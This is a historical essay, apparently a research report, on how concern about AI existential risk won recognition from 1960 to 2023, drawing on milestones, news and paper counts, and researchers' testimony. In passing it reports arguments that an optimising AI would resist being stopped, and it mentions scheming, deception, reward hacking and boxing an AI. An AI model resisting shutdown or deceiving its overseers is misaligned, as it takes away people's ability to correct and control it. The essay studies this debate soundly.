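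The essay got wide press coverage, partly because it was unusual for a leading technologist to ask for less technology. On 1 April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public debate at Stanford with Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had studied how people use technology at work, replied that Joy had tunnel vision and had ignored society's power to slow or redirect inventions.

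The longest-lasting part of his warning concerned nanotechnology, which was about to receive large sums of public money. When the US Congress passed a law to fund that research in 2003, it told officials to consider nanotechnology's possible use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Superhuman AI thus appeared in a US statute nine years before AlexNet, but only in one clause of a long law about nanotechnology, and AI researchers carried on as before.

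Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a natural comparison, since it also warned a wide audience about machines that could displace humanity. It appeared 14 years after Joy's essay, when deep learning had taken off, and it had a lasting effect. This is probably the best historical evidence that progress mattered, but it is only one pair of texts, and they differed in other ways. Joy published as the dot-com boom was ending, and after September 2001 Americans had a more immediate danger to think about. His warning covered three technologies. He also asked scientists to stop, which left researchers who agreed with him little to do except change careers. Bostrom gave researchers a problem to work on, and the subject had the backing of an institute and, soon, wealthy donors.

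### What six cases can show

| Case | Visible progress in AI | Arguments available | Institutions | Lasting recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener and the checkers program, 1960 | A program that learned to beat its author | Literal goals and late correction, from Wiener himself | None | Little. Press coverage for a few years |
| Michie's poll and Serbelloni, 1972 | Disappointing, with narrow successes such as DENDRAL | Good's intelligence explosion, and loss of control over complex networks | One meeting, with no lasting body | Little. Three failed attempts to meet again |
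| Expert systems, 1980s | Large commercial success with narrow programs | In print but seldom discussed | None for AI risk | None |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Defeat of the world chess champion | In print, with a small following among futurists | None of any size | None among researchers |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | No comparable advance | Self-copying machines and faster hardware | The Singularity Institute, founded that year with a different aim | Some for nanotechnology, little for AI |
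| Watson, 2011 | Victory in a television quiz | Nearly all of the standard ones | Two small institutes | Little |

The table is fairly strong evidence against the claim that visible progress is enough to make AI risk credible. Expert systems, Deep Blue and Watson were all public successes, but none led researchers to take up AI risk. The most obvious explanation for deep learning's different effect is that it is a general method that learns, whereas experts supplied much of Deep Blue's knowledge and nearly all of the expert system R1's.

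This distinction fits five of the cases well and the checkers program in part. Samuel's program learned, and its learning was what alarmed Wiener, but his alarm did not spread, perhaps because the program learned only one game. That explanation, however, adjusts the theory to fit the case. Watson, which learned how to weigh its evidence, also makes the distinction harder to draw. People worked out the distinction after they knew how the cases had ended, so its real test is the record after 2012.

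The cases provide less evidence about whether progress was necessary. No warning in the table won lasting recognition from AI researchers without strong progress, as the progress explanation predicts. But none of them had a well-funded organisation behind it either, so the record also fits the view that money and organisation were decisive. The period after 2012 was the first to combine rapid and general progress, worked-out arguments and serious funding. Six cases cannot separate the effects of three causes that occurred together only once, particularly when each can be present to different degrees.

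The cases are also not independent of one another. McCarthy appears in two of them, and researchers remembered the field's earlier failures. They may have shown little concern after Deep Blue in 1997 partly because their teachers had embarrassed themselves over human-level AI in the 1960s. If so, their reaction was partly a delayed effect of the disappointment that Lighthill described, and the deep-learning results had to overcome a prejudice as well as supply evidence. Researchers without that history might have taken the danger seriously after a smaller advance.

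## Dated records: milestones, documents, news and papers from 2000 to 2017

The timing only partly fits the progress explanation, under which recognition should have risen most after the most visible milestones. Several signs of recognition came before AlexNet, and the busiest period, from May 2014 to January 2015, ended more than a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

The table puts both kinds of event on one timeline. It omits the first stage of recognition, stating the danger in print, because Good and Wiener had done that by 1960.

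| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute | Specialist community |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Specialist community |
| February 2009 | A panel of leading AI researchers discusses loss of control | Mainstream research, sceptical |
| December 2009 | The standard AI textbook discusses human extinction | Mainstream research, in print only |
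| August 2012 | Two founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set out their worries about AI | Specialist community |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | Deep-learning milestone |
| 2013 | Stuart Russell first speaks publicly about the danger | The public |
| December 2013 | DeepMind presents its Atari player | Deep-learning milestone |
| May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish a warning | The public |
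| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | The public |
| January 2015 | AI researchers sign an open letter, and Musk gives $10 million | Mainstream research |
| February 2015 | DeepMind's player reaches 49 Atari games | Deep-learning milestone |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Deep-learning milestone |
| June 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Mainstream research |
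| October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on the future of AI | Government, sceptical |

### Before AlexNet

The specialist community was in place by 2012. *Timeline of AI safety*, a long online chronology, dates the Singularity Institute to 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006 the institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It changed that wording in 2007, well before AlexNet, as its work shifted toward the danger from unfriendly AI. The community's main early funders were the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The community also had close ties to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to extend human abilities, which probably did not help its standing among scientists.

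Tallinn also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In August 2012, about two months before the ImageNet results came out, he and the philosopher Huw Price published an article asking whether people could keep an advanced AI in a box. The chronology lists the centre's launch under 2013, so someone relying on that date alone could count CSER as a response to deep learning.

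In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes a *New York Times* article from 2009 that described the scientists as "Impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" and debating limits on research. So a newspaper was already attributing concern about AI to progress in AI three years before AlexNet. But in the panel's interim report, members expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control.

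That December, Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In a late chapter on philosophy (chapter 26), they list six risks of AI, from lost jobs to the end of the human race. Under the last, they describe Good's intelligence explosion, Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI. A student could meet most of the traditional case in an ordinary AI course in 2010 if the course covered that chapter.

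Both events fell short of acceptance. A few pages in a textbook do not make a subject safe to build a career on, and the panel considered the danger and mostly set it aside. But the panel provides a baseline, because it shows that the field's leaders had heard the arguments in 2009 and were not persuaded. In January 2015 Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, then AAAI president, both signed an open letter about keeping AI beneficial. Whatever moved them happened in those six years. The arguments barely changed in that time, so the arguments alone do not easily explain the shift.

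### What the warnings of 2014 and 2015 cited as progress

Russell made his first public remarks on AI risk in 2013, to a general audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He ranked possible future events by their importance to humanity and put the arrival of superintelligent AI first.

A similar line appears in the article he wrote a year later with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which the Independent published under a headline beginning "Stephen Hawking". The article calls success in creating AI the biggest event in human history, and adds that it might also be the last. It opens with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and cautions against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction because of it. One paragraph covers recent progress, with self-driving cars, a computer winning at *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google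 Now and Cortana as examples. The article treats these as symptoms of an arms race among technology companies, backed by unprecedented investment. It does not mention neural networks, ImageNet or Atari games.

Watson did not use deep learning, and the self-driving cars of the time used little of it. The phone assistants are a better case for the progress explanation, because Google had put a neural network into Android's speech recognition in 2012, so some readers already had deep learning on their phones without having been told. Investment is another possible link. In January 2014, a month after DeepMind presented its Atari player, Google bought the company for a price that newspapers put at about £400 million. This is the sort of spending the piece refers to, whether or not it was written with that deal in mind.

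They could have made the rest of their case equally well in 2005. They write that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. They take the intelligence explosion from Good's 1965 paper, add Russell's comparison with an alien arrival, and complain that almost nobody outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, came out of a private conference in Puerto Rico. It opens with a "broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily". The signatories list successes in speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering. They credit these to shared theory (probability, decision theory and statistical learning)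 combined with more data and computing power.

This list is closer to deep learning than the one in the newspaper, because AlexNet's task was image classification and deep networks had also changed speech recognition. But the letter does not name deep learning, and it describes twenty years of steady work on "intelligent agents" with no sudden break in 2012. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), summarised the letter as arguing that "rapid progress in AI" made the research timely, which is stronger than the letter's "steadily". Neither word is a good measure of what the signatories believed, since people who wanted press attention had a reason to prefer "rapid" and those who wanted cautious scientists to sign had a reason to prefer "steadily".

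Bostrom reviewed the state of the art in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* and treated neural networks as one family of statistical methods, comparable to decision trees and support vector machines. He gave more attention to games. He noted that Go programs had lately improved by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept up that rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol twenty months after the book came out.

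Bostrom, who wrote the most influential warning, had therefore underestimated deep learning, as he had in 1998. It is hard to argue that its speed frightened him into writing the book. He had also published the book's central argument, on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, in the spring of 2012 in "The Superintelligent Will", a title he reused for a chapter. Progress could still have affected how many people bought the book.

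### How people received *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book is dense and was published by a university press, but within weeks it was on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended the book.

AI researchers were more divided. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable values. He suggested that designers could choose some admirable people who are now dead and forbid the machine to do anything those people would have seriously disapproved of. One could reply that the machine would still have to work out what they would have thought about situations nobody had imagined. Others objected to the timing. Shakirov quotes Andrew Ng, who had helped start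 Google's deep-learning team and had seen much of the new progress, as saying in 2015 that there might be a chance of evil killer robots "in hundreds of years".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how the idea of AI risk entered mainstream research. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, working at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents that machine-learning systems might cause. They cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion, and said accidents could be discussed productively without them. The paper made safety a respectable research topic partly because it did not rely on the scenarios in the book that had made the topic famous. It is therefore limited evidence that researchers accepted AI risk, since someone could work on every problem on its list and still think extinction absurd.

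People who disagreed about the danger could also sign the open letter. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 people had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind, both founders of the AI company Vicarious, and Norvig. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, but so did Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage was giving AI a bad name. Tegmark had circulated the text to find common ground between the two camps. More than 11,000 people have signed it since. AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a letter to the editor, which is fair evidence that the subject had become acceptable to discuss, but much weaker evidence that AI researchers thought the danger was large.

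### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The best count of news coverage is by Fast and Horvitz. They collected every article that the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and pulled out the roughly 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, they paid three online workers to judge whether it was about AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. The list included the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

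Coverage of AI fell after the disappointments of the late 1980s, reached its lowest point in 1995, and then rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s.

The rise in coverage began three years before AlexNet. Fast and Horvitz call its cause unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks among specialists and the front-page story about the Asilomar panel. Horvitz had organised that panel, so he knew the story well but was hardly a neutral judge of its importance. Readers in 2010 and 2011 could also see progress unrelated to AlexNet, including Watson and Google's first self-driving cars. This wider progress may well explain the rise, but the deep-learning milestones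 came too late to have started it.

The result about losing control rests on small numbers. The study found 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s probably comes from a handful of articles. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers marked it. In their earlier test on paragraphs about military uses of AI, requiring two votes removed every false alarm but missed 41 percent of the real cases, while requiring one vote caught every real case but produced about one false alarm in five. The one-vote rule was sensible for a rare topic, but some of the 231 mentions are probably mistakes.

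The definition raises a further doubt because its examples of loss of control were Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film about a manipulative robot. A film review could therefore have counted as a sign of fear.

To check the result, they trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts about artificial intelligence from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. In a sample of 100 posts that the classifier had flagged, about 80 did express the fear. Reddit users and *Times* journalists were reading about the same book and the same celebrities, so the agreement shows that the trend was real but not what caused it.

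### Counting papers

Several groups have counted research papers, and most find a turning point around 2015. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, adjusting each search until about 90 percent of a sample of results was relevant, and found a significant increase from 2015. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review with a final set of 85 papers on giving machines human values, dates the start of serious publishing to about the same year. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found growth from 2016. They attribute the growth partly to deep learning but call this an assumption, and their method could not test it.

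These papers are a poor measure of concern about AI risk. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their answers, accounted for most of the growth, and that practical uses in fields such as medicine and transport drove interest in the fast-growing topics. The topics closest to the old arguments stayed small, including interruptibility (building machines that let people stop them) and reward hacking (when machines raise their score without doing the job). In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, which matter at least as much to a bank as to someone worried about AI risk. Some relevant work is also missing, because MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) decided not to publish most of its research and much of the specialists' discussion took place on blogs.

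The more serious problem is that AI research as a whole grew after 2015. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports faster growth from that year in all five subfields it covers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true growth was a little less than tenfold. If safety papers had only kept pace with the field, they would have multiplied by nearly ten without anyone becoming more worried. A count of safety papers can therefore show growing concern only if it is given as a share of all AI papers.

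*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, covers three top machine-learning conferences. It uses a language model to sort all 55,794 accepted papers into categories based on their titles and abstracts. The 2026 figures include only two of the conferences.

| Year | Safety's share of all papers | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
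| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Three years after AlphaGo, safety papers were still almost absent from these conferences. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of accepted papers grew 1.8-fold and the number of safety papers grew 7.7-fold. Most research that reaches a conference in 2024 began in 2023, so the timing of the jump fits ChatGPT's release in November 2022 very well.

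A separate count shows a similar trend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also covers conferences on AI ethics, puts safety at 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 and 6.4 percent in 2025. Over the same years, papers on AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent. A general rise in worry about AI's harms should have increased both shares, so something specific to safety must have changed.

Commercial need is one possible explanation. Companies that sell chatbots have to train them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and both kinds of work count as safety. Across all years, the LessWrong count includes 457 papers on alignment training and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but only 34 on scheming and deception, the subject closest to Bostrom's machine that behaves well until it no longer needs its makers. ChatGPT clearly gave researchers a great deal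 of new safety work, but it's less clear how many of them came to fear extinction.

Broader definitions give much larger totals. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. The LessWrong count for 2019 to 2023 is 215. Most of the gap comes from ETO's much larger collection of articles and its deliberately loose definition. This gap is a good reason to trust trends within one count more than any single total.

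### Causes that arrived together

The Hawking article, Bostrom's book, Musk's endorsement of it, the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and Musk's donation all came between May 2014 and January 2015. In December 2014 Hawking also told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in answer to a question about new typing software that predicted his words. Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016) repeats the remark.

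Timing cannot separate these causes from the milestones. A statistical analysis of yearly concern about AI risk from 2012 to 2016 would have only five scores to explain and at least five candidate causes: deep learning, the book, the money, the famous advocates and the films. With as many causes as scores, some set of weights will almost always fit perfectly, even if the scores are random. Monthly scores would help only if the causes had changed at clearly different times, and most of them changed together.

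The rival causes were also connected. In May 2014 the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced the Hawking article and noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. By January 2015 Musk was a CSER adviser too. The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn funded the conference behind the open letter, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reports in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The famous names, the donations and the letter therefore came largely from one network, which had begun to organise before AlexNet, and were not three independent signs of growing concern.

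This partly favours organisation over progress as an explanation. The network had existed in some form since 2000 and had never attracted this much attention. One possible reason is that it had become more respectable. In 2013 the Singularity Institute changed its name and gave up the "Singularity" brand, and the *Timeline of AI safety* describes the years after 2012 as a separation from transhumanism. Another is that its members and donors were watching deep learning. Musk and Tallinn had both invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. If that is why Musk gave $10 million, the money was partly an effect of progress.

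A better test is whether a bigger milestone produced a bigger response. AlphaGo was by far the most visible of the early milestones, so the months after its March 2016 match should stand out. In 2016, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley, and big technology companies formed the Partnership on AI. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, made AI safety a focus area that year and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But grants and research centres usually take months to plan, and some of these were probably under way before the match.

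Government changed its position least. In October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report considered the worry about superintelligent machines and concluded that it should have little impact on current policy. This is a clear case of famous progress that did not lead the government to recognize the risk.

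The newspaper count ends two months after AlphaGo, and the conference counts with shares begin in 2019 and 2020, so none of them measures the response to the match. The surge in safety papers after ChatGPT is easier to interpret. No new bestseller on the scale of Bostrom's preceded it, and FTX, one of the field's large new donors, had just collapsed. The growth also came mostly from outside the old network. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong count were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text were. An estimated tenth of such links were missed, which changes little. The dedicated organisations published more each year, but about 800 papers in 2026 apparently had no connection to them.

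### Two explanations from 2016

Jan Leike, who finished a doctorate in Australia in November 2016, wrote in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that "Yudkowsky's and, more importantly, Bostrom's efforts" had brought long-term concerns about AI into the mainstream media. He traced a chain of events from Bostrom's book to the Hawking article, the open letter, Musk's donation (by then mostly given to 37 research projects) and finally OpenAI. The Hawking article appeared two months before the book, however. Shakirov, writing in Moscow the same year, opened his review by crediting technical progress instead: "Recent progress in deep learning algorithms for artificial intelligence has raised widespread ethical concerns".

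Leike's introduction mentions Deep Blue, Watson, self-driving cars and AlphaGo, but he calls them all narrow, since "AlphaGo cannot play chess". His thesis concerned ideal learning agents with unlimited computing power, so a Go program had little bearing on it. He writes that after early promises of human-level AI failed, serious researchers avoided the subject for decades and "mostly crackpots" filled the gap. As evidence that this had changed, he lists seven publications by well-known scientists. Three of them, by the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, date from 2010 to 2012, so by his own list respectable people had returned to the subject before deep learning became famous.

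Leike's connections put him in a good position to see the influence of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but also made him likely to overrate it. Hutter supervised his thesis, MIRI and Bostrom's institute had helped pay for his travel, and he thanks friends in his acknowledgements for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong.

Shakirov's evidence does not quite match his opening sentence. He supports it with a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky and a published debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson that also began in 2008, so neither could have been a reaction to AlexNet. Later he writes that the arguments for danger are almost entirely independent of how people build the machine. He uses deep learning to argue about timing. He shows the best error rate on ImageNet falling from about 26 percent in 2011 to under 4 percent in 2015, below the roughly 5 percent that a human had scored, and argues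 from trends like this that superhuman AI could arrive within five to ten years. He thought people usually ignored the danger because it seemed so far away, and that deep learning had removed that reason.

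## Testimony: researchers who changed their minds and researchers who did not

Leike and Shakirov were guessing at other people's reasons, but Krueger, Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it began to fund AI safety on a large scale, have explained their own. All five mention progress in AI. But each had accepted part of the case for AI risk before that progress, and for most of them it mainly changed how soon they expected trouble.

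| Person | Progress as a reason | Arguments as a reason | Other people as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Moved human-level AI from a century away to a couple of decades | Competition could lead people to replace themselves with machines | An admirer of Kurzweil first got him interested in AI |
| Russell | Weakened the case for waiting | Was asking what would happen if AI succeeded by 1994 | None given |
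| Karnofsky | Made goal-directed AI look easier to build than he had thought | Critics had no good answer to Bostrom | Russell's agreement, and growing trust in effective altruists |
| Hinton | Moved human-level AI from decades away to very close | Copies of a network can share everything they learn | None given |
| Bengio | Moved human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years | Russell's 2019 book, which did not change his course at the time | A talk by Hinton |

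### Worried before deep learning took off

Krueger started thinking about AI as an undergraduate in 2007, when a fellow student convinced him that creating it would be the most important event in human history. He did not expect to live to see it. The machine learning he went on to study looked to him like glorified statistics, and in 2009 a professor at a summer programme in neuroscience gave a five-minute talk on deep learning and concluded, as people usually did, that it didn't work. So when he watched Hinton's online course in late 2012, AlexNet overturned what experts had told him. He was even more impressed by a smaller demonstration, a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it contained plausible invented words.

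That afternoon led Krueger to expect human-level AI sooner and set him on his career. He already feared that people would lose out, for reasons that had little to do with neural networks. Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week, but instead the world had climate change and nuclear weapons that nobody wanted. Krueger thought the competition behind these outcomes could also drive people to replace themselves with machines, piece by piece. He had also read the online arguments about AI takeover and found them pretty good, though he was never quite convinced that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over.

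Krueger joined the University of Montreal in 2013, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. He expected that the experts there either had good reasons not to worry about AI risk, looked forward to the day machines replaced people, or had not thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. Few groups in the world knew more about deep learning, so seeing the progress up close was not enough to make people worry.

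The discussion began only after Bostrom's book. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the fears, which he blamed on people reading too much science fiction, and posted the interview to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger objected, and 66 replies followed, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger has republished his first email, which is better evidence of what he thought then than his memory is. He wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He argued that a system choosing the best actions for a task would try to keep anyone from stopping it, and that competition would push companies and countries to use powerful AI whatever the long-term risk. He cited no recent result in AI, perhaps because his readers had produced several such results. He also remembers Bengio arguing that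 whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

Krueger recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for approaches older than machine learning, even though Russell ought to have been harder to dismiss than a master's student. If that is right, deep learning's success made one early warning less credible to the people best placed to act on it, because it lowered Russell's standing.

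Russell's concern did not begin with deep learning. According to Chace's *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, Russell had been thinking about the subject for more than 20 years when he lectured in Cambridge in May 2015, and the last chapter of his 1994 textbook was titled "What if we succeed?" He told Gulf News that he was not greatly shocked to find that his field might endanger humanity, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

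The best record of Russell's reasoning from before the publicity is GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Staff at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, summarised his main points in their own words a few months before the Hawking article and Bostrom's book appeared. In the late 1990s Russell organised a workshop, "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that few of his colleagues wanted to discuss the long-run effects of major advances. By 2014 his belief in the danger had not changed, but he thought the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because many parts of AI had sped up and companies could gain billions from small improvements.

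Russell also counted advances outside neural networks as progress. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, quotes Russell on a video of a four-legged robot that recovers its balance after one of its designers kicks it. He said the problem had seemed very hard and then was suddenly solved: "Locomotion: done." Robots like that relied mostly on engineers' models of balance and movement. In *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL* of *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, he called it a huge mistake to treat deep learning and AI as the same thing, and said that even AlphaGo was partly an old-fashioned search program.

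Russell had an argument that did not depend on progress in AI. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspapers the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told AI researchers this story as a warning that a missing breakthrough can arrive overnight. If he was right, a field that looks stuck is not much safer than one that is advancing quickly, and anyone who waits for visible progress may wait too long.

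GiveWell's notes also give his explanation of why colleagues avoided the subject. It had a reputation as science fiction, some researchers saw it as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. But he thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for the research. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two to develop one. Useful results might then take a few years, and government funding could follow. On this account, researchers take up a danger when they can see how to work on it, which may help explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did so much for the subject in 2016.

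### A donor who waited for the experts

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described moving from sceptic to advocate on AI risk and called this a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on it.

Karnofsky had never thought AI harmless. In a 2012 LessWrong post, a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, he explained why GiveWell, which he had co-founded, would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He imagined that the institute had designed an AI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its reasoning. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if anyone switched the AI on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

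Karnofsky's main objection was that the institute ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can take it or not. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can leave out the acting and still get most of the benefit. He thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all existing software worked that way. He also complained that Omohundro's paper on drives took for granted that an AI would have goals.

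Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* contains his full account of what happened next. Until about 2012, he thought hardly any respected computer scientists endorsed the institute's views because they knew a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to state it. He guessed that it resembled his own point about tools. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know more people in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have specific reasons for dismissing the danger.

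After Bostrom's book came out, Karnofsky found its critics' objections weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. Russell agreed that there was a real problem. The reports Karnofsky heard from the conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that the problem was real.

An example with invented numbers shows why the experts' silence could change his mind so much. Suppose he thought there was an 80 percent chance that experts had a strong hidden counterargument, and a 90 percent chance that, if they did, a famous book attacking their complacency would prompt them to state it. Since no such argument appeared, the chance that one exists falls from 80 percent to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29 percent.

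That reasoning does not rely on any result in AI. Karnofsky mentions deep learning separately, as one of several lesser factors. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as the Atari player did, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Neural networks were also very hard to inspect, while his idea of a safe tool depended on people being able to see how it reached its answer. So for Karnofsky, deep-learning progress supported the claim that AI will pursue goals, on which AlexNet provided no evidence. He revised his timeline later, during 2015, after he had accepted that the risk was real, and the revision made the subject more attractive to fund.

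Some of his memories can be checked against what he wrote at the time, and they match it well. He recalled in 2016 that he had always thought the subject deserved more serious attention. In a post published by GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. In June 2014, a month before the book came out, he wrote that his best guess was that the lack of activity was not justified. The book therefore confirmed a suspicion he already had.

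Karnofsky had, however, seen one endorsement of the kind he said was missing. In 2011 he had a long written exchange with Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, which GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" One endorsement evidently did not sway Karnofsky much, and he was more troubled that nobody could judge the value of safety work done so long before the machines it was for existed.

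He also admits, as people seldom do, that he became more willing to believe the effective altruism community's arguments as he came to think better of the community. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, and in a later interview with Wiblin he gave roughly a 50% chance that things would go well even if people stayed reckless.

### Two pioneers who moved in 2023

Hinton and Bengio had heard the arguments for AI risk for years, and both changed their public position in 2023 after seeing what large language models could do. Their cases come closest to an experiment, because comparing a scientist with his earlier self removes many of the differences, such as training and temperament, that make Krueger hard to compare with his labmates.

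Krueger remembers Hinton as one of the leaders who played down the danger in the mid-2010s. But at the Royal Society in London in 2015, a New Yorker reporter heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, echoing Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

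So by 2015 he already doubted that people could stay in control, and the problem seemed remote only because he expected such machines to be decades away. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that in May 2023 he said he had thought they were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In 2015 he had put them at least 55 years away, so he seems to have remembered his old view fairly well. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought the machines were very close to human intelligence.

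A language model's explanation of a joke helped change Geoffrey Hinton's mind. Analytics Vidhya's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* describes how he made up a joke and asked PaLM, a model at Google, where he worked, to explain it. PaLM explained clearly why it was funny. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says he had always used explaining jokes as a test of real understanding, and that Google's chatbots passed it before OpenAI's did.

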